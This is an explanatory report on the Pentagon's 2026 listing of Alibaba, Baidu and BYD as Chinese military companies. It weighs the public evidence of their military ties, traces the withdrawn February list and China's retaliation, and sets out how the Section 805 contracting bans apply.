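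The lawsuit forced the Pentagon to produce the administrative record, meaning the documents it relied on for the decision. The Pentagon filed a notice that it was doing so with the federal court in San Jose on 30 July 2026, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The docket lists two exhibits with the notice but does not describe what is in them. Alibaba complained about missing evidence five weeks before this filing, so its complaint was not a response to the record.

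The record the Pentagon produces may not all be made public. The Pentagon blacked out a crucial part of its report on DJI, and it could keep classified material from Alibaba too. The first major ruling, in October, did not settle whether the evidence is good enough. The judge blocked the lobbying ban, which penalizes Pentagon contractors whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba, but did not rule on the listing itself, 凤凰网 reported.

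The Pentagon's published reasons for listing Alibaba and Baidu are word for word the same, but the evidence behind them may differ. Two companies can each have an "indirect affiliation with SASAC" through different partners, for example one through a joint venture and the other through a sales contract. The Pentagon would need separate evidence for each company, and for BYD it would also have to identify a zone.

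## What public evidence links the three firms to the Chinese military?

Of the three companies, Alibaba has the best-documented links to China's defense sector. US officials have also accused it of helping the People's Liberation Army (PLA) directly, but the newspaper that reported the accusation could not verify it. The best-known evidence about Baidu is a research paper whose military-linked authors used its public chatbot. The Pentagon's claims about BYD are brief, and policy researchers and lawmakers have added almost nothing to them, though they give details about other Chinese companies.

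The significance of the evidence depends on the kind of link it shows. A company that sells cloud services to an army unit is supplying the military. If an army researcher downloads a free AI model, the military is using the company's product, but the company may know nothing about it. A joint venture with a state-owned company is only a tie to the state, which can be enough for a 1260H listing but isn't evidence of military supply.

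### The White House memo about Alibaba

A White House memo dated 1 November 2025, shortly after Trump met Xi in South Korea, accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against US targets, according to Barchart's *White House memo alleges Alibaba aided Chinese military cyber operations*. The Financial Times reported on the memo about two weeks later.

Officials claimed in the memo that Alibaba gives the Chinese authorities and the PLA customer data, including "IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records", TRT World reported. They also claimed that the company provides AI services to the PLA and that its employees passed on knowledge of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, according to Barchart. These are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, so attackers can exploit them before a fix exists.

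If the claims are true, Alibaba has supplied the military with help for hacking rather than office software. The claims are hard to assess. The memo includes declassified top-secret intelligence, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025), so officials may have had good evidence. But the Financial Times could not independently confirm the claims, and the memo gave no details of what the Chinese military was targeting, Bloomberg Government noted. The claim about employees also leaves open whether they acted for the company, on their own or under government orders.

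Many outlets and politicians have since repeated the accusation, which can make it look better supported than it is. *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, cited it when explaining Alibaba's listing. Within days of the story, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued in a press release, *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), that Alibaba must hand over customer data and software vulnerabilities because Chinese law applies to it everywhere. That argument applies to every company in China, and it explains how Beijing could make Alibaba help but doesn't show that it did.

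Alibaba told the news agency AFP that "the assertions and innuendos in the article are completely false". It also called the anonymous leak a malicious attempt to undermine Trump's trade deal with China, according to Free Malaysia Today.

### Alibaba's venture with an arms maker

A link through a satellite-positioning company in Shanghai is easier to check. The sanctions-data firm Kharon traced it through corporate records, and its analysts Liao and Bacic (2026) suggested in *Why Did the U.S. Label Alibaba as a Chinese Military Company?* that it might help explain the Pentagon's decision. This is their inference, since a Pentagon spokesperson declined to give further details.

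Alibaba and Norinco, the state-owned maker of tanks and artillery, launched Qianxun Spatial Intelligence as a joint venture in 2015. Norinco still owns 32%. An Alibaba investment vehicle gave up its 50% stake in 2018, but two executives tied to Alibaba, one of them its president of public affairs, together still own about 45%. Liao and Bacic consider the change more of a reshuffle than an exit. Alibaba's cloud business also works with Qianxun and promoted the partnership in a July 2025 news release.

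Qianxun built a network of ground stations that improves the precision of BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS. The PLA uses BeiDou in combat training, airborne operations and field exercises. Qianxun has also worked with Norinco on two drone-related patents, and two of its other partners have sold to the PLA.

The joint venture with Norinco is good evidence that Alibaba has a tie to the state. SASAC owns Norinco, so the venture would fit the Pentagon's claim that Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated with SASAC". In a 2019 interview with SASAC, Qianxun's chief executive said that national strategy and social needs had brought Alibaba and Norinco together.

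Alibaba's link to Qianxun is weaker evidence of military supply. Precise positioning also has civilian uses, and the drone patents come from Qianxun's work with Norinco, not from Alibaba. Since 2018 the ownership link has run through individuals rather than Alibaba itself, which could matter if a court had to decide whether the association is "close". Liao and Bacic quote Alibaba's general denial that it is "a Chinese military-industrial enterprise".

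Lawmakers have alleged a closer connection with Norinco. In May 2025 the chairs of the House committee on China and the Senate Committee on Aging, with other members of Congress, urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to act against Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. In their letter, they accused Alibaba's cloud division of working with Norinco and GTCOM, a translation and data company, to support "data translation, surveillance, and weapons development" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

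Helping Norinco develop weapons would be a direct contribution to the arms industry, but the lawmakers make the claim in one sentence and don't specify the weapons, services or contracts. They also cite "golden shares", small state-held stakes with special powers. The letter says entities linked to the Communist Party acquired such shares in key Alibaba subsidiaries in 2022, along with board seats and vetoes over sensitive content and data operations. That is evidence of state influence over what Alibaba publishes and how it handles data, but not of work for the PLA.

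### Qwen in PLA documents

PLA documents also mention Alibaba's Qwen models. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it "very likely" that the PLA uses models from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. A few months later, Reuters reviewed PLA tenders from 2025 and found a dozen that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment about military use of Qwen.

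In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked to buy sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US export rules restrict, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET, describes the request as one of hundreds for advanced American AI hardware. The two researchers have also seen PLA requests to deploy models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek.

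The laboratory's plans were clearly military, but it was trying to buy chips, not anything from Alibaba. It could get Qwen-32B for free because Alibaba publishes the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an "open-weight" model on their own machines without an Alibaba account, and Alibaba can't see what they do with it or switch it off.

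Open-weight models make it much harder to tell a military supplier from a company whose product is simply widely used. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts downloads of Qwen models at more than 700 million. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that developers have published over 100,000 modified versions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The consultancy Trivium China (2025) noted that several major American technology companies have also used Qwen.

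Military use of a company's AI models does not by itself make the company a military supplier. Recorded Future also judged that the PLA very likely uses models from Meta and OpenAI, and few people would take that as evidence that Meta works for the Chinese army.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA will benefit from progress in China's civilian AI industry, both by hiring private vendors and by adopting open models. On that view, Alibaba strengthens the PLA whenever it publishes a better model, whatever its intentions. This is a reasonable security concern about open models, but it doesn't establish any dealings between Alibaba and the PLA.

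Stronger evidence of such dealings would include a contract for Alibaba to run Qwen on its own servers for an army unit, or to train a special version of the model. The White House memo's claim about AI services may refer to something like this, but the published accounts don't say what the services were.

When the Pentagon listed it in June 2026, Alibaba said that it was not a Chinese military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (Tang 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding*, Associated Press). This could be true even if many PLA laboratories ran Qwen.

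### Baidu and the Ernie paper

On 12 January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a university laboratory affiliated with the PLA's Strategic Support Force, then its branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare, had used Baidu's Ernie Bot in its research. According to Verdict, the researchers wrote in an academic paper that they had used commercial language models, including Ernie, to teach a military AI system to deal with unpredictable human enemies.

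Investors reacted by selling Baidu's Hong Kong shares, which closed 11.5% lower on the next trading day, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu's ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army*. Baidu replied that it had no business collaboration with the paper's authors or their institutions and had not provided them with any "tailored service", and noted that Ernie Bot was available to the public. The South China Morning Post amended its article to reflect the statement, Hi-Network's *Baidu denies any ties to reported Chinese military training* reported.

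The paper shows that military researchers used a public product, and nothing in these accounts contradicts Baidu's explanation. Baidu had opened Ernie Bot to the general public the previous August, so the researchers could have used it like any other customer. But people who use an online chatbot send their questions to the company that runs it, so Baidu could in principle have noticed or blocked military users, which Alibaba could not do with downloaded copies of Qwen.

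Baidu also made a broader denial at the time, telling the state-run China Daily that it had no collaboration with any military institution (Meng, 2024, *Baidu strongly refutes rumor surrounding Ernie bot in recent reports*).

The lawmakers' letter of May 2025 describes research ties that come close to this line. In 2017 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, chose Baidu to lead a national AI laboratory. Its partners included Beihang University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

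All three partners have since won AI-related contracts from the PLA, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study of contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. The academy and its institutes won 92 contracts. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software to generate virtual targets for drones. Beihang, one of the seven universities that MIIT supervises, was among the top 15 suppliers.

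The laboratory may be the public evidence that best matches the Pentagon's claim about Baidu, because joint research with Beihang could count as an affiliation with MIIT. The Pentagon could also have cited the planning agency's support as state assistance, as it did with DJI. But the Pentagon mentions neither in its notice, and the letter doesn't describe any work the laboratory did for the PLA. Baidu's denial could be accurate, since Beihang is a university under a civilian ministry, not a military institution.

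The lawmakers also write that Baidu bought high-performance computers from Sugon, a company under US sanctions for aiding China's nuclear weapons program. This claim is weaker than it looks because Baidu was the customer. Their letter marks companies as involved in military-civil fusion if they supply the military or its end users or buy from them, so a purchase is enough.

Baidu called the suggestion that it is a military company "entirely baseless" after its listing, Tang reported.

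### Who sells AI to the PLA

If Alibaba or Baidu regularly sold AI to the Chinese military, one might expect to find them in its purchasing records. Several groups have studied these records since 2025, but they counted different things. McFaul and colleagues looked at contracts the PLA had awarded. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, another CSET study, examined requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants to buy. The data company Datenna, in *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), searched a much larger set of records for two Chinese words meaning "smart" and "intelligent". Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, focused on DeepSeek's models.

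| Study | Records | Period | What they show |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 AI-related contract awards | 2023–2024 | 1,560 organizations won at least one contract |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023–2024 | What the PLA wants, not who supplied it |
| Datenna | 1,617 tenders from over 850,000 procurement records | Since 2020 | Main themes of AI purchases and profiles of winners |
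| Cheung and Lau | Dozens of notices calling for DeepSeek-based tools | About six months of 2025 | Private companies won most of the contracts |

The first study is the most informative about sellers. McFaul and colleagues found AI-related notices with keyword searches and an OpenAI language model, and had a person decide when the two methods disagreed. They then investigated the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. State-owned arms groups and research institutions with long-standing military ties took 11 of the top 15 places in the ranking.

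Most of the 243 private firms in the group were small, and 208 had less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount shareholders have committed to invest. The private firms' contracts were worth about $170,000 on average, compared with almost $750,000 for state-owned companies. iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of iFlytek, was the only private firm to win 20 or more contracts.

Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are not among the private suppliers that the study describes in detail, which include the satellite-data company PIESAT and the drone makers JOUAV and Tengden. Only five of the organizations are headquartered in Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province. Large consumer technology companies therefore don't seem to be typical direct sellers of AI to the PLA, at least in the public records. This makes commercial sense, since a $170,000 contract is worth very little to a company of Alibaba's size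 and could drive away foreign customers.

None of this rules out sales by the three companies. The study leaves out classified purchases and did not investigate the more than one thousand organizations that won only one contract. It also credits a subsidiary's contracts to the parent company only if the subsidiary discloses the connection on its website. Ownership can be hard to follow. iFlytek Digital's parent reportedly sold its shares in the company in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the ultimate owners afterwards, much as Alibaba-linked executives kept a stake in Qianxun.

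The PLA can also get large developers' technology through smaller companies that win its contracts. Cheung and Lau describe one such company, Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells AI hardware built mainly on Huawei processors and has won one of the biggest PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. The award notice for such a project may name the contractor but not the model's developer or the chipmaker. The same could happen with Alibaba's Qwen, so a count of the company's own contracts might miss much of the PLA's use of Alibaba's technology.

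The requests for proposals are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what companies have delivered. They range from tracking ships to making deepfakes. Probasco and colleagues found that most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and that the PLA was trying to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry. Outsiders can't easily check these findings, since the documents are no longer online and the researchers left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

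### BYD

Studies of AI purchases are little help with BYD, since an army would not normally record purchases of BYD's cars, buses or batteries as AI. Evidence about BYD would more likely come from vehicle tenders, shareholder registers or factory addresses.

The sources that describe other companies' military links give no such details about BYD. In explaining the June list, the FDD brief cites the White House memo for Alibaba and notes that the robot maker Unitree acknowledged receiving money from sources connected to the Chinese military. For RoboSense, it points to sensors that the company probably supplies for the army's four-legged robots. It names BYD only as one of the major companies added. It offers little more on Baidu, which it calls one of Beijing's "national AI champions", a description that shows at most a tie to the state.

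The table of Chinese companies in the lawmakers' letter doesn't include BYD either, but it covers only companies listed on US stock exchanges, and BYD isn't listed on one.

The letter's claims about other companies in the car industry, if accurate, would be firmer evidence of military links. The House Select Committee on the CCP says that Geely, a BYD competitor, supplied more than 1,000 sedans to the PLA and promoted this as the model's "military career". The letter also includes an image from a 2022 state television broadcast that the lawmakers say shows a Hesai sensor on an autonomous PLA combat vehicle. Both would be examples of equipment reaching the military, although supplying ordinary sedans is weak evidence that a company helps make weapons. The lawmakers also say that China's Airborne Missile Academy founded the battery maker CALB and that the state still owns part of it.

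Neither the letter nor the FDD brief gives a comparable sale, state shareholder or factory location for BYD. They therefore don't help explain the Pentagon's claims about SASAC, MIIT and a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, and provide no evidence that BYD supplies the PLA.

BYD responded to the listing in an announcement on 9 June. The company called the designation "unwarranted", the state-run China Economic Net reported (王, 2026). BYD denied being a Chinese military company or a military-civil fusion contributor to China's defense industry, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026). It said it would make a further announcement if it asked for a review or went to court.

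## Why was the list published, withdrawn and published again?

The Pentagon has never explained why it withdrew a new list in February 2026, or why it then waited almost four months to issue a nearly identical one. The most likely reason is that the Trump administration did not want to upset Beijing before a summit, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. Doubts about Alibaba, Baidu and BYD probably weren't the cause, because the Pentagon had already decided by October 2025 that all three qualified for the list.

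### The October 2025 letter

On 7 October 2025, nine months after the previous list, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told the heads of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees in a letter that more companies belonged on the list. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) made the letter public seven weeks later.

Feinberg named Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, Eoptolink, Hua Hong Semiconductor, RoboSense, WuXi AppTec and Innolight, according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site that relayed Bloomberg's reporting. He wrote that the department had "determined" that all eight were Chinese military companies. The law requires that determination before a listing, but Bloomberg could not establish whether the Pentagon had formally added the companies, and the Pentagon published nothing at the time.

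Six of the eight were on the June list. Eoptolink and Hua Hong were not, and the Pentagon has given no reason. Eoptolink makes optical modules that carry data between machines in data centers, as does Innolight, which the Pentagon did list. Hua Hong is China's second-largest contract chipmaker. The Pentagon may have concluded that the two companies do not operate in the United States, or it may have changed its mind about their ties to the Chinese state. Hua Hong has still faced US restrictions. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had told at least one American manufacturer in writing to stop supplying some of Hua Hong's facilities, according to FDD (2026).

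The list also grew after October. The June version has eleven new parent companies that Feinberg had not named, including NIO, TP-Link and Unitree. In a letter of 18 December, released by the House Select Committee on China (2025), lawmakers welcomed the reports about Feinberg's letter and asked for more additions, including some of these companies. Ordinary work on a longer list could therefore explain part of the delay between October and February.

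### The version of 13 February

On Friday 13 February 2026 the Pentagon put a new list on public display at the Federal Register. It withdrew the list "minutes later without explanation", according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). A timeline in the Chinese business magazine Caixin puts the gap at about half an hour.

*Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declined to comment and that the Office of the Federal Register told Military.com it has no involvement in the policies of the agencies whose documents it publishes. The decision to withdraw the list therefore came from the Pentagon or from someone who could instruct the Pentagon.

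The February list never took legal effect because it had only been placed on "public inspection", a stage before publication at which the Federal Register describes documents as unpublished. The Pentagon's June notice therefore calls the list of 7 January 2025 the most recent one. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not listed between February and June, although anyone who had seen the withdrawn version knew they probably would be.

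The companies reacted as if the listing were real. Baidu said it "categorically rejects" its inclusion, and Alibaba indicated it would go to court, which it did four months later. The early warning may also explain why investors reacted calmly to the June announcement. On 8 June, Alibaba's US-traded receipts were down 1% in afternoon trading, Baidu's 2.1% and BYD's 0.7%, according to Fortune.

### One withdrawal or two

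Caixin reported in *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) that the Pentagon withdrew the list a second time. The notice reportedly disappeared from the Federal Register website on the evening of 14 February, a day after it was first published and removed. According to the magazine's timeline, which is marked as AI-generated, it had reappeared that morning. In June, Caixin repeated its report of a second withdrawal.

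The official record supports only one withdrawal. The Federal Register's *02/13/2026 Public Inspection Issue* (2026) mentions a single letter from the agency asking to withdraw the document, and says the document would "remain on public inspection" until the close of business on Tuesday 17 February.

This probably explains what Caixin saw. If the Office of the Federal Register put the withdrawn notice back on display, as its note said it would, visitors to the site on Saturday would have found the list again without any new decision by the Pentagon. The explanation isn't complete, because the page then disappeared three days early. A second letter sent the next day also could not appear in the record for 13 February. But there was nothing left to withdraw by then, so "retracted twice" is best read as describing what happened on the website.

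### The two memory-chip makers

DLA Piper found only one notable difference between the February and June lists. The Pentagon dropped ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading makers of memory chips, from the February list but kept both on the June list.

CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, and YMTC makes NAND flash, which keeps files when the power is off. YMTC has been under strict US export controls since December 2022. According to Caixin, it sued the Pentagon in December 2025 to get off the 1260H list, arguing that it has no ties to the Chinese military.

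YMTC and CXMT never left the list, although some news reports said that the June version "restored" them. The Pentagon's published reasons for keeping them are ties to the state rather than to the armed forces. It says that YMTC is indirectly owned by SASAC and indirectly affiliated with MIIT and with SASTIND, the arms-industry regulator. For CXMT it cites only SASAC and MIIT.

The Pentagon has not explained why it wanted to remove YMTC and CXMT or why it changed its mind. YMTC's lawsuit might have made the Pentagon doubt its evidence, but that would not explain why it also wanted to remove CXMT. The removals could have been a gesture to Beijing, or a mistake. *Pentagon lists Alibaba, BYD, Baidu as firms supporting China's military* (Kim, 2026) reports that American critics of China objected to the removals, so political pressure may have led to the reversal.

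The two versions may also differ in length. The Washington Times (2026) counted 154 companies and subsidiaries in February, while the Pentagon gave a figure of 188 in June. Two chipmakers can't account for a difference of 34, so either the newspaper counted differently or the Pentagon added subsidiaries that DLA Piper did not consider notable.

### The truce and the summit

Trump and Xi agreed on a broad trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, about three weeks after Feinberg's letter. They also planned to meet in Beijing in early April 2026. On 12 February, the day before the Pentagon posted and withdrew its list, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved several other measures against Chinese technology ahead of that meeting. The shelved measures included a ban on China Telecom's US operations, limits on Chinese equipment in American data centers and a ban on sales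 of TP-Link routers.

Trump then asked to postpone the summit because of the fallout from the Iran war, Kim reported, and the two leaders met in Beijing in May. A photo caption in OPB's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026) dates the state dinner to 14 May. The Pentagon issued the list 25 days later.

These dates are well documented, but the motive is an inference. No named official has said that the Pentagon held back the list for the summit, and Kim describes the idea as speculation. It is still a good inference because it fits the other measures that the administration had reportedly shelved and explains why a short postponement became a long one. *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, BYD To Chinese Military List, Then Reportedly Pulls Filing* (Haider, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the release was at first put off only until the following week.

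The trade truce is a weaker explanation, at least for the months after February. When the Pentagon published the list in June, the truce was still in force but the Beijing meeting was over.

The summit theory doesn't explain why the Pentagon posted the list in the first place. The April meeting was already public knowledge in February, so if the administration had a firm policy of avoiding friction, the Pentagon either didn't know about it or didn't follow it. The White House or another department may have stepped in only after seeing the list online.

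A dispute over CXMT and YMTC could also have caused the withdrawal. That would explain the main difference between the two versions, but not the length of the delay, since putting two names back takes little time.

The Pentagon may also have needed to strengthen its case files. Its internal report on WuXi AppTec is dated 29 May 2026, more than three months after the withdrawn list, although it could be an update of an older document. Pharma Manufacturing's *Pentagon adds WuXi AppTec to list of 'Chinese military companies'* (2026) reports that the company's entry in the February list already cited indirect ownership by SASAC, so the Pentagon had at least a summary of its case by then.

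The Pentagon also had a practical reason not to wait much longer, because the ban on its contracts with listed companies took effect on 30 June and contracting officers would have needed a current list. The delay probably made little difference to the companies' legal position, since the ban would not have applied before that date even if the February list had stood.

The Pentagon may have missed a legal deadline, depending on what "annually" means in the law. Seventeen months passed between the two lists, which is too long if the law requires an update every twelve months but not if it requires one list per calendar year.

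### What Beijing said

The Chinese embassy in Washington objected on the day of the announcement. It accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, said that Chinese companies obey the law wherever they do business, and asked for a "fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for them, Tang reported.

Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian made much the same complaint and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. The commerce ministry went further, saying that Washington had disregarded the consensus Trump and Xi had reached in Beijing. It demanded that the United States revoke the listings and threatened "firm and forceful countermeasures" if it did not. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*, a newsletter article that translates the statements, calls the commerce ministry's tone unusually sharp by recent standards.

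Beijing did not discuss the Pentagon's evidence in any of the three statements. It objected to the practice of listing companies but did not answer the claims about SASAC and MIIT. Answering them would have been awkward, because both bodies are part of the Chinese government and know what dealings they have with Alibaba, Baidu and BYD.

### The sanctions of 22 June

Two weeks after the listing, on 22 June, China's commerce ministry added ten American companies to its export control list. It barred Chinese exporters from selling them "dual-use" items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, and ordered a stop to deliveries already under way. People and companies in other countries may not pass on dual-use items that originate in China to the ten companies either. Exporters can apply for an exception if a sale is necessary.

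| Company | Location | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Aveox | California | Electric motors and power systems |
| Red Cat Holdings | Utah | Military drones |
| Teal Drones | Utah | Military drones (owned by Red Cat) |
| IMSAR | Utah | Small radar systems |
| Jaia Robotics | Rhode Island | Small water drones |
| Ball Aerospace & Technologies | Colorado | Satellites and sensors (now part of BAE Systems) |
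| Oshkosh Defense | Wisconsin | Military vehicles |
| L3Harris Maritime Services | Virginia | Services for naval ships |
| MP Materials | Nevada | Rare earth mining and magnets |
| USA Rare Earth | Oklahoma | Rare earth mining and magnets |

The formal announcement mentions only national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation. In a separate statement, a ministry spokesperson said the measure was partly a response to Washington's "malicious" additions to the Pentagon's list, according to the Henan government's *China bans dual-use item sales to 10 US companies* (2026).

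Within minutes, the finance ministry barred Chinese government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies, including units of Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and General Dynamics. It gave no reason, according to Associated Press' *China sanctions 10 U.S. defense companies in tit-for-tat response* (2026). The measure is very likely connected to the 1260H list, given its timing and its resemblance to the Pentagon's ban on contracts with listed companies. The ministry exempted American-owned businesses established in China, so any of the 46 companies can still sell these bodies what its subsidiaries make in China.

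Both measures probably do their targets little harm. The United States has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, and most of the 46 companies had almost no Chinese government business to lose. Trivium China's *Beijing targets US defense and rare earth firms with new restrictions* (2026) doubts that MP Materials or USA Rare Earth depends on Chinese suppliers, since Washington is counting on both to end China's dominance in rare earth magnets. The drone makers are more exposed because they may need magnets and other parts from China, although the US government was already pressing them to find other suppliers.

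The choice of targets suggests that Beijing wanted to respond to the Pentagon without widening the dispute. It could have matched the Pentagon's additions more closely by targeting American consumer or biotechnology companies. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) interprets the narrow response as a sign that China saw more benefit in avoiding escalation.

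Still, Beijing did more than it had in the past. When the Pentagon listed Tencent and the battery maker CATL in January 2025, China protested but took no visible countermeasures, according to Geopolitechs. The newsletter had put the chance of retaliation in June 2026 at only about 30%. This time, however, a listing had a legal consequence, the contract ban, and Beijing could see the update as the first major US escalation since the Busan truce. Geopolitechs also suspects that China was responding to other US sanctions and telecom restrictions at the same time, in which case the 1260H list was not the only cause of the measures.

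### After June

Neither government let the dispute stop their talks. Xi visited Washington in September for a second summit, which did not resolve the two countries' technology disputes, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The main policy result was a two-month extension of the trade truce, which had been due to expire in November, according to the Associated Press's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

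On 9 November, China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reported the same extension for suspended trade and investment bans on 11 others. Both suspensions apply to companies that China had listed in April 2025, during the tariff war, and give no relief to the ten companies sanctioned in June 2026.

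China has suspended a near-total ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which electronics and weapons makers use. On 24 November it also extended that suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). American buyers in general can therefore still apply for these materials, but the ten companies remain under a separate ban on dual-use goods from China.

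## What does being on the list change?

The Pentagon has not been allowed to sign new contracts with Alibaba, Baidu or BYD since 30 June 2026, and from mid-2027 it also may not buy their products through other companies. Almost all their other business with Americans remains legal. The 1260H list does not freeze a company's assets, block exports to it or restrict investment in it. The US government uses three other lists for those purposes, as Geopolitechs points out. The most serious risk for the three companies is being added to one of these, the NS-CMIC list, which bars Americans from trading a company's shares.

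### The two purchasing bans

Congress attached the main penalty to the list in Section 805 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, which became law in December 2023. The section contains two bans, according to the text in Wifcon's *Prohibition of the Department of Defense Procurement*, a page on a federal contracting website:

- Under the entity ban, in force since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or with any business that a listed company controls.
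- Under the product ban, from 30 June 2027, the Pentagon may not buy goods or services that "include goods or services produced or developed by" such a company, whoever the seller is.

"Control" means the power to decide a business's important matters, as it does in US reviews of foreign investment. The entity ban therefore covers BYD's subsidiaries, although the Pentagon named none of them in June. It would not normally cover an American start-up in which Alibaba owns a few percent.

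Neither ban applies to contracts that the Pentagon signed before the ban's starting date, even if it later extends or renews them. There are also exceptions for intelligence activities and for services that connect to another company's network, such as mobile roaming.

The most important exception is for components. Arnold & Porter's *FY24 NDAA Navigating Expanded Restrictions* (2023) defines a component as an item that the government receives as part of a finished product or of another component. Lawyers disagree about how far this exception narrows the product ban. WilmerHale thinks the Pentagon may still buy finished goods that contain parts from listed companies. Kobes and colleagues assume that the ban will cover components and are unsure only about subcomponents. WilmerHale's reading fits the text better, because Congress exempted components from both bans without qualification. If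 WilmerHale is right, the product ban mainly stops other companies from reselling a listed company's finished goods to the Pentagon, and probably from building the listed company's services into their own.

The Pentagon could settle the question in its contracting rules, but it is behind schedule. Congress wanted rules for the entity ban by December 2024 and for the product ban by the middle of 2025. The Pentagon issued rules for the entity ban on 29 June 2026, the day before that ban took effect. They are in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a memo that changes the contracting rules until a permanent version replaces it. A revision the following month still had an empty paragraph marked "Reserved" after the entity ban, presumably for the product ban.

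In the July revision, the Pentagon told its contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all purposes except the lobbying ban, which a court order had temporarily lifted for the company.

Some descriptions of the entity ban are too broad. The Pentagon's rule doesn't clearly extend the ban to subcontracts, although Kobes and colleagues write that it already covers them. A separate ban on buying weapons from Chinese military companies applies to subcontracts "at any tier", but the entity ban has no such wording. Section 805 restricts what the Pentagon buys and doesn't cover a contractor's dealings with Alibaba for other customers. Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026) overstates the restriction when it reports that defense contractors may no longer work directly with listed companies.

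A contractor that can't replace a listed supplier in time can ask for a waiver, but it must give a "compelling justification" and a plan for phasing out the supplier's products. According to the Department of War's *NDAA Section 805 Inquiries*, the application must explain how critical the product is to a military mission and show that no mature market for alternatives exists. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of defense for industrial base policy, warned contractors not to wait until 2027 to apply, because that would be "a painful process for everyone", Federal News Network reported.

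### An example: buying from BYD

BYD has built electric buses in California, and an American military base might want to buy one. The base might order it from BYD's subsidiary or from an independent dealer. It might also buy an American-made truck that runs on BYD battery cells, and later order a replacement BYD battery for it. In this example, all the contracts are new and the Pentagon has granted no waiver.

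| Purchase | Section 805 from 30 June 2026 | Section 805 from 30 June 2027 | Separate battery laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYD bus from BYD's subsidiary | Illegal | Illegal | Make little difference |
| BYD bus from an independent dealer | Legal | Illegal | Make little difference |
| American truck with BYD cells | Legal | Probably legal, because the cells are components | Unclear from October 2027; probably illegal from 2028 for new military vehicle programs |
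| Replacement BYD battery from a distributor | Legal | Illegal | Illegal from October 2027 |

A dealer that BYD doesn't control can sell a BYD bus to a military base for one more year. After that, the sale is barred, because the bus is a finished product from a listed company and the exception covers only components. The exception is narrow enough that it covers a BYD battery inside a truck but not the same battery ordered by itself, which counts as a finished product.

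Starting in October 2027, Section 154 of the same act separately bans the Pentagon from buying batteries made by BYD, CATL and four other Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *US to Ban Pentagon Battery Purchases From China’s CATL, BYD* (2024). The ban clearly covers the replacement battery, but it is less clear whether buying a truck counts as buying the battery inside it. Pentagon officials still had to define the rule's scope, according to *US to Ban Pentagon Battery Purchases From China's CATL, BYD*, a version of the same report in the trade journal AJOT.

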